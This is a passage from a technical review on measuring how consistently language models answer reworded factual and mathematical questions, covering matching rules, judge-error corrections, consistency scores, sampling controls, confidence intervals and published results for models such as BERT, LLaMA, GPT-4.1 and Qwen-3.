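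What counts as declining to answer can also be unclear. Haas and colleagues cite a reply that the television series *Severance* never specifies how long a character worked in his department, when the reference answer is seven years. That reply could be an abstention or a false claim. The grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026) also leaves room for doubt. It marks "incomplete" answers as incorrect and answers "too vague to make a factual claim" as not attempted, so a judge could defend either grade for "Scotland" when the question asks for a city.

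Asked who governed Assam from February to May 1949, a model correctly named Sri Prakasa but added that he served until May 1950, which conflicts with the dates in the question. The grader's verdicts on this reply varied. An evaluator can compare only the part that answers the question and ignore errors in the rest. The stricter rule, which *Cortex* uses, marks an answer wrong if it adds a false claim. A similar rule for comparing two model answers would make wordier models look less consistent, because their answers contain more details that can conflict.

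### When matching does not carry over

A matching rule should be transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Equality between normalised strings is transitive, but several of the looser rules are not. If two places match whenever one contains the other, Glasgow matches Scotland and Scotland matches Edinburgh, but Glasgow doesn't match Edinburgh. With a 3% tolerance, 100 matches 103 and 103 matches 106, but 100 and 106 differ by 6%. Perfect two-way entailment would be transitive, but a model that estimates entailment may still match A with B and B with C while rejecting A with C.

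This matters when a method sorts answers into groups, as semantic entropy does. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar sample several answers to one question and process them in sequence. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing cluster. If the two entail each other, the answer joins that cluster, and otherwise it starts a new one. The entropy is then

H = −∑ p(C) ln p(C),

where p(C) is the probability of cluster C. It is zero when all the answers share one meaning and rises as they spread out. (Its use for detecting errors belongs to a later section.)

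Suppose a program uses this procedure with the rule about containing places, and the three answers are equally likely. If it reads Scotland first, Glasgow and Edinburgh both join Scotland's cluster and the entropy is 0. If it reads Glasgow, Scotland and Edinburgh in that order, Scotland joins Glasgow's cluster, but Edinburgh doesn't match Glasgow and starts its own. The entropy is then 0.64, and the majority answer is "Glasgow or Scotland". If it reads Edinburgh first and Glasgow last, the entropy is still 0.64, but the majority answer is "Edinburgh or Scotland".

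Pairwise consistency avoids this problem because it doesn't use clusters. Two of the three pairs match in every order, so the score is always 0.67. A score calculated from the clusters would be 1 in the first order and 0.33 in the other two. Researchers who need a majority answer must still group the answers, but they can convert them to a common level, such as the city, before comparing them. This makes matching transitive again, although "Scotland" can't be converted to a city and needs its own label.

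### Correcting for the judge's errors

Even with a clear rule, the judge will sometimes misapply it. Let c be the true pairwise consistency, e the rate at which the judge separates pairs that match, and f the rate at which it accepts pairs that differ. A share c(1 − e) of all pairs match and receive the right verdict. Another share, (1 − c)f, differ but count as matches by mistake. The measured consistency m is the sum of the two:

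m = c(1 − e) + (1 − c)f.

With c = 0.90 and e = f = 0.05, m is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. The judge is right 95% of the time, but its errors raise the measured inconsistency from 10% to 14%. Nearly a third of the pairs it labels different (0.045 out of 0.14) actually match. A perfectly consistent model would score 0.95.

The errors cancel only when c = f/(e + f), which is 0.5 if the two rates are equal. When c is higher, the judge understates consistency. A judge with the lopsided error rates reported in *Beyond Case Law* would score a true consistency of 0.90 as about 0.77.

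Solving the equation for c gives the correction:

c = (m − f) / (1 − e − f).

To estimate e and f, the researcher labels a random sample of pairs by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts. Suppose that 360 of 400 pairs match and 40 differ, and that the judge wrongly labels 18 of the matching pairs as different and 2 of the differing pairs as matching. Both error rates are then 5%, and a measured score of 0.86 becomes 0.81/0.90 = 0.90 after correction. A 95% interval for e runs from about 3% to 8%, which alone puts the corrected score between 0.88 and 0.93. The estimate of f is much rougher because it is based on only 40 pairs, but it matters less because few pairs differ.

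It is often more efficient to sample by verdict. The researcher checks some of the pairs that the judge accepted and some that it rejected, and finds the share of true matches in each group. If these shares are p₁ and p₀, then

c = m·p₁ + (1 − m)·p₀.

This lets the researcher spend more of their effort on rejected pairs, where the mistakes are concentrated. In Wei and colleagues' check of the SimpleQA grader, the grader accepted 94.4% of the person's answers. Including the 15 it wrongly rejected raises the figure to 95.9%.

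Both corrections depend on labels from the same kind of answers as the test. A judge that does well on one-word replies may do worse on paragraphs, so rates measured on a model that gives short answers may not apply to one that gives long answers. The formulas also correct only an average over pairs. In scores that depend on a whole paraphrase set, grading errors add up as drifted paraphrases do. If a grader wrongly rejects 1.6% of correct answers, independently each time, a model that answers nine wordings correctly has about a 13% chance of at least one wrong grade.

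## Scoring consistency and separating it from accuracy and chance

After matching and grading the answers, the researcher has, for each question, a list of the model's answers to the different wordings and a list of their grades. Several scores summarise these lists, and they can give very different impressions of the same answers.

### The scores in a worked case

Suppose a model answers five wordings of a question with A, A, A, B and C. A is correct, and the first wording is the original. Let n be the number of wordings, nₐ the number that received answer a, and pₐ = nₐ/n. Let cⱼ be 1 if the answer to wording j is correct and 0 otherwise.

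| Score | Formula for one question | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise consistency | ∑ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)] | 3/10 |
| Share of the commonest answer | max pₐ | 3/5 |
| Entropy | −∑ pₐ ln pₐ | 0.95 |
| Accuracy on all wordings | ∏ cⱼ | 0 |
| Accuracy on any wording | 1 − ∏ (1 − cⱼ) | 1 |
| Set disagreement | 1 if at least two grades differ, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Mismatch | 1 if the original's grade differs from the majority grade, otherwise 0 | 0 |

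Five wordings form ten pairs, and only the three pairs among the A's agree, so pairwise consistency is 0.3 even though three of the five answers are the same. The mismatch score is 0 because the original wording received the majority grade. If the original had been the wording answered with B, the same five answers would have scored 1.

The score for a whole test is the average over its questions. Elazar and colleagues average within each relation first and then across relations. Otherwise a relation with 20 templates, which has 190 pairs per fact, would far outweigh one with two templates, which has one pair per fact.

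The maximum entropy rises with the number of paraphrases. For five paraphrases with five different answers, it is ln 5, or 1.61. Faghih and colleagues divide entropy by the logarithm of the number of paraphrases, which turns 0.95 into 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also report the chance that two randomly drawn paraphrases receive different labels, 1 − ∑ pₐ². Here that chance is 0.56, while the share of disagreeing pairs is 0.70. The chance is lower because the formula allows the same paraphrase to be drawn twice.

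Published rates also depend on whether the set of wordings includes the original question. For Qwen-3 0.6B on SimpleQA, Faghih and colleagues report a mismatch rate of 9.1% and a set disagreement rate of 8.2%. The second figure must exclude the original wording, because otherwise every mismatch would also count as a set disagreement, and the set disagreement rate could not be the lower of the two. Their breakdown by original grade seems to include the original wording, and it gives a set disagreement rate of 15.6%.

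If answers are graded only as right or wrong, the share of questions answered correctly on at least one wording minus the share answered correctly on every wording must equal the set disagreement rate, so published figures can be checked against each other. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, Faghih and colleagues report 96.5% correct on at least one wording, but they give two different figures for the share correct on every wording, 70.0% and 87.2%. These imply disagreement rates of 26.5% and 9.3%. The first matches their breakdown of set disagreement, but neither matches their headline rate of 15.05%.

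### Comparing answers or comparing grades

Correctness consistency compares the grades of the answers instead of the answers themselves, which makes a large difference when a model is often wrong. In the next table, the answers are always A, A, A, B, C, and only the correct answer changes.

| Correct answer | Pairs with the same answer | Pairs with the same grade |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3/10 | 4/10 |
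| B | 3/10 | 6/10 |
| D | 3/10 | 10/10 |

If the correct answer is D, the model has given three different wrong answers but still gets a perfect score for correctness consistency. Faghih and colleagues measured the size of this effect on mathematical questions, where a program can compare the numbers. For LLaMA-3 8B on MATH-500, two randomly drawn paraphrases received different grades 11% of the time but different numerical answers 45% of the time. GPT-4.1 was right far more often on GSM8K, and its figures were 8% and 10%. On the factual benchmarks they compared only grades, so a switch from one wrong city to another does not appear in their results.

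Grades can also differ when no two answers conflict, because abstentions get their own label. Qwen-3 0.6B answered none of the original SimpleQA questions correctly, and the majority grade was never "correct" either, so its entire 9.1% mismatch rate comes from switches between wrong answers and abstentions.

The same thing happens, to a lesser degree, with stronger models. GPT-4.1 had a mismatch rate of 13.9% on SimpleQA. It answered 38.3% of the original questions correctly. Of these, 11.3% were no longer graded correct in the majority vote, while 7.2% of the other questions became correct. These changes amount to 4.3% and 4.4% of all questions, so accuracy barely moved. The remaining 5% or so of mismatches must be switches between wrong answers and abstentions. Declining to answer is often better for a user than a wrong answer, so reporting these switches separately from changes in correctness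 would be clearer.

### How accuracy constrains consistency

Let a and b be a model's accuracies under two wordings, and x the share of questions that it answers correctly under both. The share it answers correctly under at least one wording is a + b − x, which cannot exceed 1. Therefore

x ≥ a + b − 1.

If each question has one correct answer, two correct answers must be the same, so a model with accuracy a on one wording and b on another gives the same answer to at least a + b − 1 of the questions. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) states this bound for a model and its compressed copy, and the arithmetic is the same for two wordings. Averaged over all pairs of wordings in a set, consistency is at least twice the average accuracy, minus 1.

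Agreement between right/wrong grades has a different minimum from agreement between answers, because two different wrong answers get the same grade. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares the errors of people and image classifiers, derives that grade agreement ranges from |a + b − 1| to 1 − |a − b|, where a and b are the two accuracies. The table shows both minimums for two equally accurate wordings.

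| Accuracy under each wording | Minimum agreement between answers | Minimum agreement between right/wrong grades |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 38% | 0% | 24% |
| 5% | 0% | 90% |

A model with 95% accuracy must score at least 90% on consistency, but at 38% accuracy no two answers have to agree. GPT-4.1's accuracy was about 38% on SimpleQA and 94% on GSM8K, so some of the difference in its consistency on these benchmarks results from the difference in accuracy alone.

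One way to adjust for this is Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance that also appears in studies of model judges. If errors under the two wordings fell on questions independently, the grades would agree at the rate

e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

If two sets of answers are each 95% accurate and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of questions, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out in a study of vision models. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, e, by rescaling the observed agreement, o, to (o − e)/(1 − e). An observed agreement of 96% then gives a kappa of 0.58 when both accuracies are 95% and 0.92 when both are 50%.

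Kappa does not completely remove the influence of accuracy. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that kappa's possible range depends on the two accuracies, and that kappa is undefined when both are perfect. Independence is also a very low baseline for two wordings of the same question, because some questions are hard however they are phrased. Even a model that is quite sensitive to wording should therefore have a kappa well above zero.

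Elazar and colleagues split the facts by whether any template produced the right object. BERT-large had a pairwise consistency of 65.2% on facts it got right at least once and 48.1% on the rest. They conclude that models are more consistent when they have the knowledge. This is plausible, but the split itself produces part of the difference, because every fact that the model got right under all templates falls into the first group and scores 100%. The model got 29.5% of facts right under all templates and 65.7% under at least one, which suggests that such facts make up roughly 45% of the first group.

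### XParaCon, a score based on accuracy alone

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, proposes a score called XParaCon for multiple-choice questions. Each question has three wordings: the original and two paraphrases by different models. The answer options appear in eight random orders, so a model can be right under one wording in, say, six orders out of eight. The score takes the standard deviation of the three accuracies for each question, averages it over all N questions and converts the result to a logarithm:

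XParaCon = −log₂[(1/N) ∑ SDᵢ].

A higher score means that accuracy varies less between wordings, and each additional point halves the average standard deviation. On general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B scores 2.186, which corresponds to an average standard deviation of 0.22, and Llama-3.1-405B scores 3.272, which corresponds to 0.10. The score would be infinite if accuracy never varied.

XParaCon does not measure whether a model's answers agree. A model that picks a different wrong option under each wording has an accuracy of zero every time, so the standard deviation of its accuracy is also zero. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) cites a similar earlier argument that variation in accuracy does not reflect which responses the model gave.

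The score also depends on accuracy, since a model that is nearly always right or nearly always wrong has little room to vary. On the mathematical questions, Mistral-7B was right only 34% of the time and scored 2.728, while Llama-3.1-8B was right 74% of the time and scored 1.924. This difference does not show that Mistral-7B understands rewordings better. Choi also kept only questions on which Llama-3.1-8B was correct in all eight orders under one or two of the three wordings, about a third of the candidates. This selection lowers Llama-3.1-8B's score in particular.

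### The effect of adding wordings

Accuracy on any wording rises with the number of wordings, for the same reason that worst-case error rates rise with the number of attempts. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of answering correctly under each wording, independently. Over ten wordings, its accuracy on any wording is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

With five wordings it would be 23%. Accuracy on all wordings instead falls as more wordings are added. A model that is right 95% of the time, again independently, is right under all ten wordings on only 60% of questions. Real answers to paraphrases are correlated, so these changes are usually smaller but in the same direction.

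*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) shows the effect in real data, with the share of questions that got a single consistent answer falling steadily as the number of wordings rose from one to six. The paper treats this as a sign that its paraphrases vary the wording while keeping the meaning. But the share can never rise when a wording is added, and paraphrases that changed the meaning would also lower it. Adding the paraphrases in reverse order produced nearly the same curve, which suggests that no single paraphrase caused most of the decline.

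Pairwise consistency has the same expected value for three wordings or thirty, provided they come from the same population. The share of wordings that get the most common answer, however, depends on how many there are, because it cannot fall below one half with two wordings or one tenth with ten.

To compare sets of different sizes, a researcher can calculate what each would score with r wordings. If m of a question's n answers are correct, the expected accuracy on any of r randomly chosen wordings is

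1 − C(n − m, r)/C(n, r),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. With two correct answers out of eight, this gives 0.25 for one wording, 0.79 for four and 1 for all eight. The corresponding formula for accuracy on all wordings is C(m, r)/C(n, r).

### Does one correct answer show hidden knowledge?

Elazar and colleagues take accuracy on any wording as a measure of how far models "have" the required knowledge. Faghih and colleagues call it maximum capability and treat it as an approximate upper bound on a model's knowledge. If they are right, the gap between this score and ordinary accuracy consists of facts the model has stored but does not reliably produce. The 5% example suggests that the gap may instead come from giving the model many chances to guess.

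Faghih and colleagues reply that a model is very unlikely to guess correctly when it writes its own answer. Asked for the capital of France, a model that knew only that the answer was a city would have thousands of candidates. On this view, even one correct answer is strong evidence of knowledge. The argument depends on the format, because on a four-option test a model guessing at random would answer 58% of questions correctly at least once in three tries.

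The reply holds if models guess uniformly, but models with partial knowledge guess from a much shorter list. Always naming a relation's most common object, for example, gets nearly a quarter of ParaRel facts right. And if a model has learned the decade of an event but not the year, and picks a year from that decade at random for each of ten wordings, it will pick the right one at least once about 65% of the time.

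Faghih and colleagues' results suggest that luck matters more on some benchmarks than others. On SimpleQA, Qwen-3 1.7B in reasoning mode answered about 78% of the paraphrases and was almost always wrong. Only 4.7% of questions received at least one correct answer, so blind guesses rarely succeed on this benchmark. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of questions correctly in their original wording and 49.2% in at least one wording. That increase is probably not all luck, although a better-informed model also makes better guesses.

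Many TruthfulQA questions concern popular misconceptions, which leaves fewer plausible answers than in SimpleQA. Qwen-3 0.6B got none of the original SimpleQA questions right, but its TruthfulQA score rose from 20.4% to 43.1% when a correct answer to any wording of a question counted. Most of that increase seems unlikely to be hidden knowledge. Grading errors also inflate the score, since one wrongly accepted answer is enough for a question to count as correct.

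A stricter threshold would reduce the role of luck. In the example with a 5% chance of a correct answer per wording, requiring two correct answers out of ten instead of one lowers the score from 40% to about 9%. A researcher could also sample ten answers to the original wording and check whether ten rewordings produce more correct answers. Faghih and colleagues consider repeated sampling and rewording complementary and not directly comparable, but this comparison would still show whether rewording does more than extra attempts would.

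### Repeating the identical prompt

A researcher can separate the effect of wording from sampling variation by asking the question several times in each wording and calculating two agreement rates. Within-wording agreement, W, is the share of answer pairs that match when both answers are to the same wording, and between-wording agreement, B, is the share that match when the wordings differ.

Suppose a model is asked where Anne Redpath died and, whatever the wording, answers Edinburgh 60% of the time, London 30% and Glasgow 10%. Two answers then match with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. A test with one sample per wording would report 54% disagreement, although the wording has no effect. The control would reveal this, because W and B would both be 0.46.

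Now suppose that a second wording reverses the figures for Edinburgh and London. W is still 0.46, but B falls to 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1² = 0.37. The difference of 0.09 is the effect of the wording. In general, if the two wordings give answer a with probabilities pₐ and qₐ, and W is averaged over both,

W − B = ½ ∑ (pₐ − qₐ)².

This is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

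Greedy decoding should remove the random variation, but it exaggerates small differences in probability. If one wording gives Edinburgh 46% and London 44%, and another gives the reverse, greedy decoding produces two different answers every time. With sampling, W − B would be only 0.0004. Both results are correct, because greedy decoding shows which answer is most likely under each wording, while sampling shows how much the probabilities moved.

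*Unstable Intelligence* (2025) shows how much answers can vary by chance when the wording stays the same. Cicek, Ulu and colleagues asked ChatGPT ten times, with identical prompts, whether each of 719 hypotheses from marketing and management papers was true or false. In mid-2025, using GPT-5 mini, ChatGPT was right all ten times on 72.9% of the hypotheses.

In 2025, the model was right all ten times on 72.9% of hypotheses and wrong all ten times on 13.9%. Its consistency rate is the sum of the two, 86.8%, which matches the figure Cicek and colleagues report. The other 13% or so received both verdicts, and Cicek says in Washington State University's *AI gets a D* that several split five to five. For GPT-3.5 in 2024, the corresponding figures were 66.3% and 13.9%, which add up to 80.2%.

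Across those identical prompts, the model was also right at least once on 86.1% of the hypotheses but every time on only 72.9%. A paraphrase study that sampled once per wording could find a similar gap and wrongly attribute it to the wording. The 13% does not carry over directly to factual questions, because predicting a study's outcome is a different task and true/false questions allow only two answers. The model also strongly tended to say "true" (it was right on only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the original research had not supported), and this bias alone raises consistency.

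Two studies outside factual question answering compare repeats with rewordings, and their results differ sharply:

- *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested vision-language models that score a robot's progress on a task. Over ten identical calls, the scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09, compared with 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction.
- *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) sampled 20 responses per prompt from 42 models, using open-ended prompts. Average similarity was 0.821 between responses to the same prompt and 0.781 between responses to an original and its paraphrases.

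Random variation was therefore minor in the robot study, but in *Artificial Hivemind* it accounted for most of the difference between responses. A researcher testing a new model or task cannot assume either result, so they have to run the control.

### Why temperature zero may not be enough

Temperature controls how random a model's sampling is, and zero normally means greedy decoding. Even at temperature zero, a model hosted on a provider's servers can give different answers to the same prompt.

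Rounding is one reason the same prompt can produce different answers. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting tiny differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher. Every later token then follows from a different text, so long answers have more opportunities to diverge.

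The provider may also route requests to different hardware, update the model or change default settings. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* included its control partly because hosted services may apply such defaults and do not guarantee identical outputs. Faghih and colleagues used deterministic decoding but reported no repeated runs, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement they found in the hosted GPT models would have occurred without rewording. Sending the repeats and paraphrases in mixed order would help, because a change by the provider would then affect both equally.

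### Calculating intervals

A consistency score also depends on which questions happen to be in the test. The bootstrap, a method that resamples the data, estimates this uncertainty:

1. Draw N questions at random from the N in the test, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all the answers to each drawn question together.
3. Recalculate the score.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

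To estimate a confidence interval for consistency, researchers should resample questions rather than pairs of answers. Nine wordings of a question produce 36 pairs, but the pairs all come from the same nine answers about one fact. Treating them as independent could make the interval up to six times too narrow.

GPT-4.1's mismatch rate on 1,040 SimpleQA questions is 13.9%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%. Its rate on MATH-500 is 4.9%, but that is only seven of 143 questions, and the interval is about 1% to 9%. Small differences between models on MATH-500 are therefore weak evidence that one is more consistent than another.

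To compare two models, the researcher should use the same resampled questions for both and calculate the difference in their scores for each resample, which requires a common set of questions. In Faghih and colleagues' SimpleQA results, the number of questions scored ranges from 813 to 1,124 across models. The missing questions are unlikely to be a random sample if they are mostly ones on which the judges disagreed.

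In template collections such as ParaRel, the choice of relations is a further source of uncertainty. BERT-large's consistency averages 61.1% across 31 relations, with a standard deviation of 23.0 points. To generalise to other relations of the same kind, a researcher would resample whole relations, which gives an interval of roughly 8 points either side of the average.

None of these intervals accounts for uncertainty from the choice of paraphrases. Resampling the paraphrases in the same way would create duplicates, which always agree and so inflate the consistency score. Recalculating the score on random subsets without duplicates, or checking whether the result holds on a second set of paraphrases, is safer.

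## How consistent models have been measured to be

### Fill-in-the-blank results, 2021 to 2023

In 2021 Elazar and colleagues tested seven masked models on ParaRel's 31 single-answer relations. The most consistent, BERT-large, gave the same answer to both wordings in 61.1% of pairs, and the least consistent, ALBERT-base, did so in 49.8%. BERT-large's accuracy on the original LAMA templates was 48.1%, and it was right under every template for 29.5% of the facts. These figures are averages over relations that differ a great deal.

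Elazar and colleagues expect that consistency would be even lower without the restricted answer lists. Awkward templates, however, lower the scores. BERT-large was more consistent on facts that it got right under at least one wording.

In each of the three model families, the larger version was 2 to 4 points more consistent than the smaller one. Size mattered less than family. RoBERTa-large scored 56.3%, below the smaller BERT-base at 58.5%. BERT may have had an advantage because its training text came mainly from Wikipedia, and the ParaRel facts match Wikipedia summaries.

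Two years later, Hagström and colleagues tested much larger models on the cleaned data, ParaRel*. The number in each LLaMA model's name is how many billions of parameters (values set by training) it has. BERT-large has about a third of a billion.

| Model | Accuracy | Pairwise consistency | Accuracy on all wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
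| LLaMA-13B | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| LLaMA-65B | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.43 |

Between 7B and 65B, consistency rose only from 0.67 to 0.71, or about one point for each doubling in size. (Atlas, a far smaller model that looks up documents, scored higher than any of the LLaMA models.)

The last column suggests that getting more facts right did not make a model's correct answers more stable across wordings. BERT-large was right under every wording for about 60% of the facts it got right with the original template (0.29 out of 0.48), and LLaMA-65B for about 57%. The comparison is rough, because it uses averages over relations and because the extra facts that LLaMA-65B got right are probably rarer and harder to elicit. But the large gain in accuracy clearly didn't bring a similar gain in consistency.

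### Chat models on factual questions

Faghih and colleagues made the most detailed measurements on chat models, testing 13 models on free-form answers under greedy decoding. GPT-4.1 performed best on both factual benchmarks, SimpleQA (mostly obscure facts) and TruthfulQA. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and it is now several generations old, so its results do not describe current frontier models.

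In the table, the first accuracy figure is for the original wording and the second is for the majority grade across the wordings. All figures are percentages.

| Model | SimpleQA: accuracy | Mismatch | Set disagreement | TruthfulQA: accuracy | Mismatch | Set disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3 → 38.4 | 13.9 | 29.7 | 76.3 → 75.1 | 9.1 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8 → 16.3 | 19.1 | 33.8 | 56.6 → 56.3 | 16.4 | 28.3 |
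| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.7 → 15.1 | 6.9 | 18.0 | 70.6 → 69.9 | 11.1 | 25.3 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 3.5 → 2.9 | 15.7 | 32.9 | 28.8 → 28.8 | 17.2 | 36.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 0.9 → 0.9 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 30.9 → 26.8 | 19.0 | 29.9 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 1.1 → 0.6 | 21.8 | 47.2 | 16.9 → 16.9 | 23.1 | 39.2 |

Paraphrasing the SimpleQA questions changed GPT-4.1's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, but the grade changed on about one question in seven, and three in ten paraphrase sets contained at least two different grades. GPT-4.1 answered 25.0% of the questions correctly under every wording, so it missed at least one paraphrase of roughly a third of the questions it had answered correctly in their original wording. GPT-4o answered 19.8% of the questions correctly in their original wording but 7.6% under every wording, a drop of about three fifths.

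Correct answers were more likely to stay correct on TruthfulQA. GPT-4.1 answered 58.5% of the questions correctly under every wording and GPT-4o answered 40.2%, in both cases about three quarters of the model's original accuracy. LLaMA-3 8B answered 13.1% correctly under every wording, less than half of its original accuracy.

A low mismatch rate can be misleading when models differ in accuracy. LLaMA-3.1 8B had a very low mismatch rate on SimpleQA, but it declined to answer 95.9% of the original questions. On TruthfulQA, where it declined fewer than half, its mismatch rate was 19.0%, higher than LLaMA-3 8B's.

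GPT-4.1-mini's mismatch rate on SimpleQA was 6.9%, half that of GPT-4.1, because a switch between two wrong answers doesn't count as a mismatch. The smaller model rarely declined to answer, and 79.9% of its original answers were wrong. Its lower rate therefore doesn't show that it gives steadier answers than GPT-4.1. On TruthfulQA, where both models are usually right, GPT-4.1 had the lower mismatch rate.

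### How gains and losses cancel

A model can have the same accuracy under two wordings even if its results on many individual questions change. The accuracies match whenever the number of questions it gets right only under the first wording equals the number it gets right only under the second. With 38% accuracy under each wording, up to 76% of the questions could change between right and not right, because the two sets of correctly answered questions might not overlap.

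The published rates for Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA imply that it answered 65 of 385 questions correctly in the original wording. Under the majority grade, it lost 22 of those and gained 22 others, so its accuracy stayed at 16.9%. Another 45 questions switched between a wrong answer and an abstention, bringing the number that changed grade to 89.

More generally, let a be the original accuracy, l the share of correct answers that rewording loses, and g the share of the remaining questions that it turns correct. Then

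change in accuracy = (1 − a)g − a·l.

GPT-4o answers 56.6% of TruthfulQA questions correctly in their original wording. When the questions are paraphrased, it gets 11.2% of those questions wrong, but correctly answers 14.0% of the questions it had originally missed. The losses amount to 6.3% of all questions and the gains to 6.1%, so overall accuracy falls by about a quarter of a percentage point.

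If the original wording is no easier for the model than its paraphrases, gains and losses should roughly balance, because a model with borderline knowledge of an answer is as likely to fail on the original as on any paraphrase. A clear imbalance suggests that the original and the paraphrases differ systematically. LLaMA-3.1 8B shows such an imbalance on TruthfulQA, with losses of 8.3% of all questions and gains of 4.2%.

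### Right, wrong or no answer

The mismatch rate includes switches between a wrong answer and an abstention, as seen earlier in the GPT-4.1 figures for SimpleQA. The next table uses Faghih and colleagues' flip rates to separate these switches from changes that involve a correct answer, for four models on both benchmarks. Each figure is a percentage of all questions, and the three columns add up to the mismatch rate, apart from rounding.

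| Benchmark and model | Correct answers lost | Correct answers gained | Switches between wrong and abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA: GPT-4.1 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| SimpleQA: GPT-4o | 6.3 | 2.9 | 9.9 |
| SimpleQA: LLaMA-3 8B | 1.1 | 0.5 | 14.1 |
| SimpleQA: Qwen-3 1.7B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 20.8 |
| TruthfulQA: GPT-4.1 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| TruthfulQA: GPT-4o | 6.3 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| TruthfulQA: LLaMA-3 8B | 6.1 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
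| TruthfulQA: Qwen-3 1.7B | 5.7 | 5.7 | 11.7 |

For the small models on SimpleQA, nearly all of the measured instability is in whether they answer at all. LLaMA-3 8B and Qwen-3 1.7B get so few of these questions right that rewording can rarely make them lose a correct answer. On TruthfulQA, by contrast, most of the changes for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and LLaMA-3 8B involve a correct answer. The two benchmarks therefore measure rather different kinds of instability. The first column shows how often rewording makes a right answer disappear, which ranges from about 1% to 6% of all questions.

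Even in the first column, the published figures do not show whether a lost answer became a wrong answer or an abstention.

On SimpleQA, GPT-4o's abstentions rose from 55.8% of questions under the original wording to 65.6% under the majority grade, while its wrong answers fell from 24.4% to 18.1%. For these totals to hold, at least two thirds of the switches in the last column must have been from a wrong answer to an abstention. GPT-3.5's abstentions also rose, from 54.4% to 66.6%. The paraphrases therefore mostly made these two models more likely to abstain, but also left them with somewhat fewer correct answers.

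The shift did not appear in every test. GPT-4o's abstention rate on TruthfulQA hardly changed (31.1% to 30.6%), and LLaMA-3 8B declined slightly fewer SimpleQA questions when they were reworded. The shift's cause is unclear, but the shift shows that a paraphrase can affect whether a model answers, separately from which answer it gives.

### Model size and long reasoning

Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen-3, Alibaba's family of open models, with and without reasoning mode, in which the model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Averaged over all four benchmarks, larger models and models using reasoning were more accurate and had fewer mismatches. The results on the factual benchmarks are less uniform, as the table shows. Each cell gives the percentage without reasoning, then with it.

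| Qwen-3 model | SimpleQA: mismatch | SimpleQA: abstentions on original wording | TruthfulQA: mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 9.1 → 28.4 | 90.3 → 38.2 | 21.9 → 20.0 |
| 1.7B | 21.8 → 13.7 | 62.4 → 21.1 | 23.1 → 17.7 |
| 4B | 20.3 → 18.8 | 48.5 → 26.6 | 19.0 → 10.9 |
| 8B | 16.3 → 20.2 | 49.0 → 57.8 | 15.7 → 8.0 |
| 14B | 16.3 → 19.2 | 24.8 → 60.0 | 11.7 → 9.9 |
| 32B | 15.0 → 20.5 | 28.0 → 46.1 | 13.7 → 9.5 |

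Without reasoning, the mismatch rate on TruthfulQA fell from more than 20% for the two smallest models to between 12% and 14% for the two largest. On SimpleQA it fell from 21.8% at 1.7B to 15.0% at 32B. The 0.6B model does not fit this trend because it declined to answer nine in ten questions.

Reasoning lowered the mismatch rate at every model size on TruthfulQA and both mathematical benchmarks, but raised it at four of the six sizes on SimpleQA. This is surely partly because reasoning cannot supply an obscure fact the model never learned. With reasoning, accuracy on SimpleQA stayed below 4% even for the 32B model, which scored 4.2% without reasoning.

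But that would explain only why reasoning fails to help. The table suggests why it can also raise the mismatch rate. Nearly all SimpleQA mismatches for these models are switches between wrong answers and abstentions, and such switches can be most frequent when a model declines about half of the questions. At every size except 8B, the mismatch rate rose where reasoning moved the abstention rate closer to 50% and fell where reasoning moved it further away. Six models are too few to settle the point, but the pattern fits the idea that reasoning mainly changed how readily Qwen-3 declined to answer.

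On TruthfulQA, reasoning also reduced the share of correct answers that the 8B and 32B models lost under the majority grade, from 9.4% to 3.7% for the 8B model and from 10.7% to 4.4% for the 32B model. The 0.6B model did not benefit, losing 27.1% without reasoning and 28.0% with it.

The researchers could score fewer questions in reasoning mode (262 instead of 382 for the 8B model on TruthfulQA), so the two runs cover different sets of questions. If the missing questions were hard to grade, their absence would make reasoning look better than it is. With fewer than 300 questions, the 95% intervals also extend 3 or 4 points either side of the estimate, so the results can't reliably rank the three largest models in reasoning mode.

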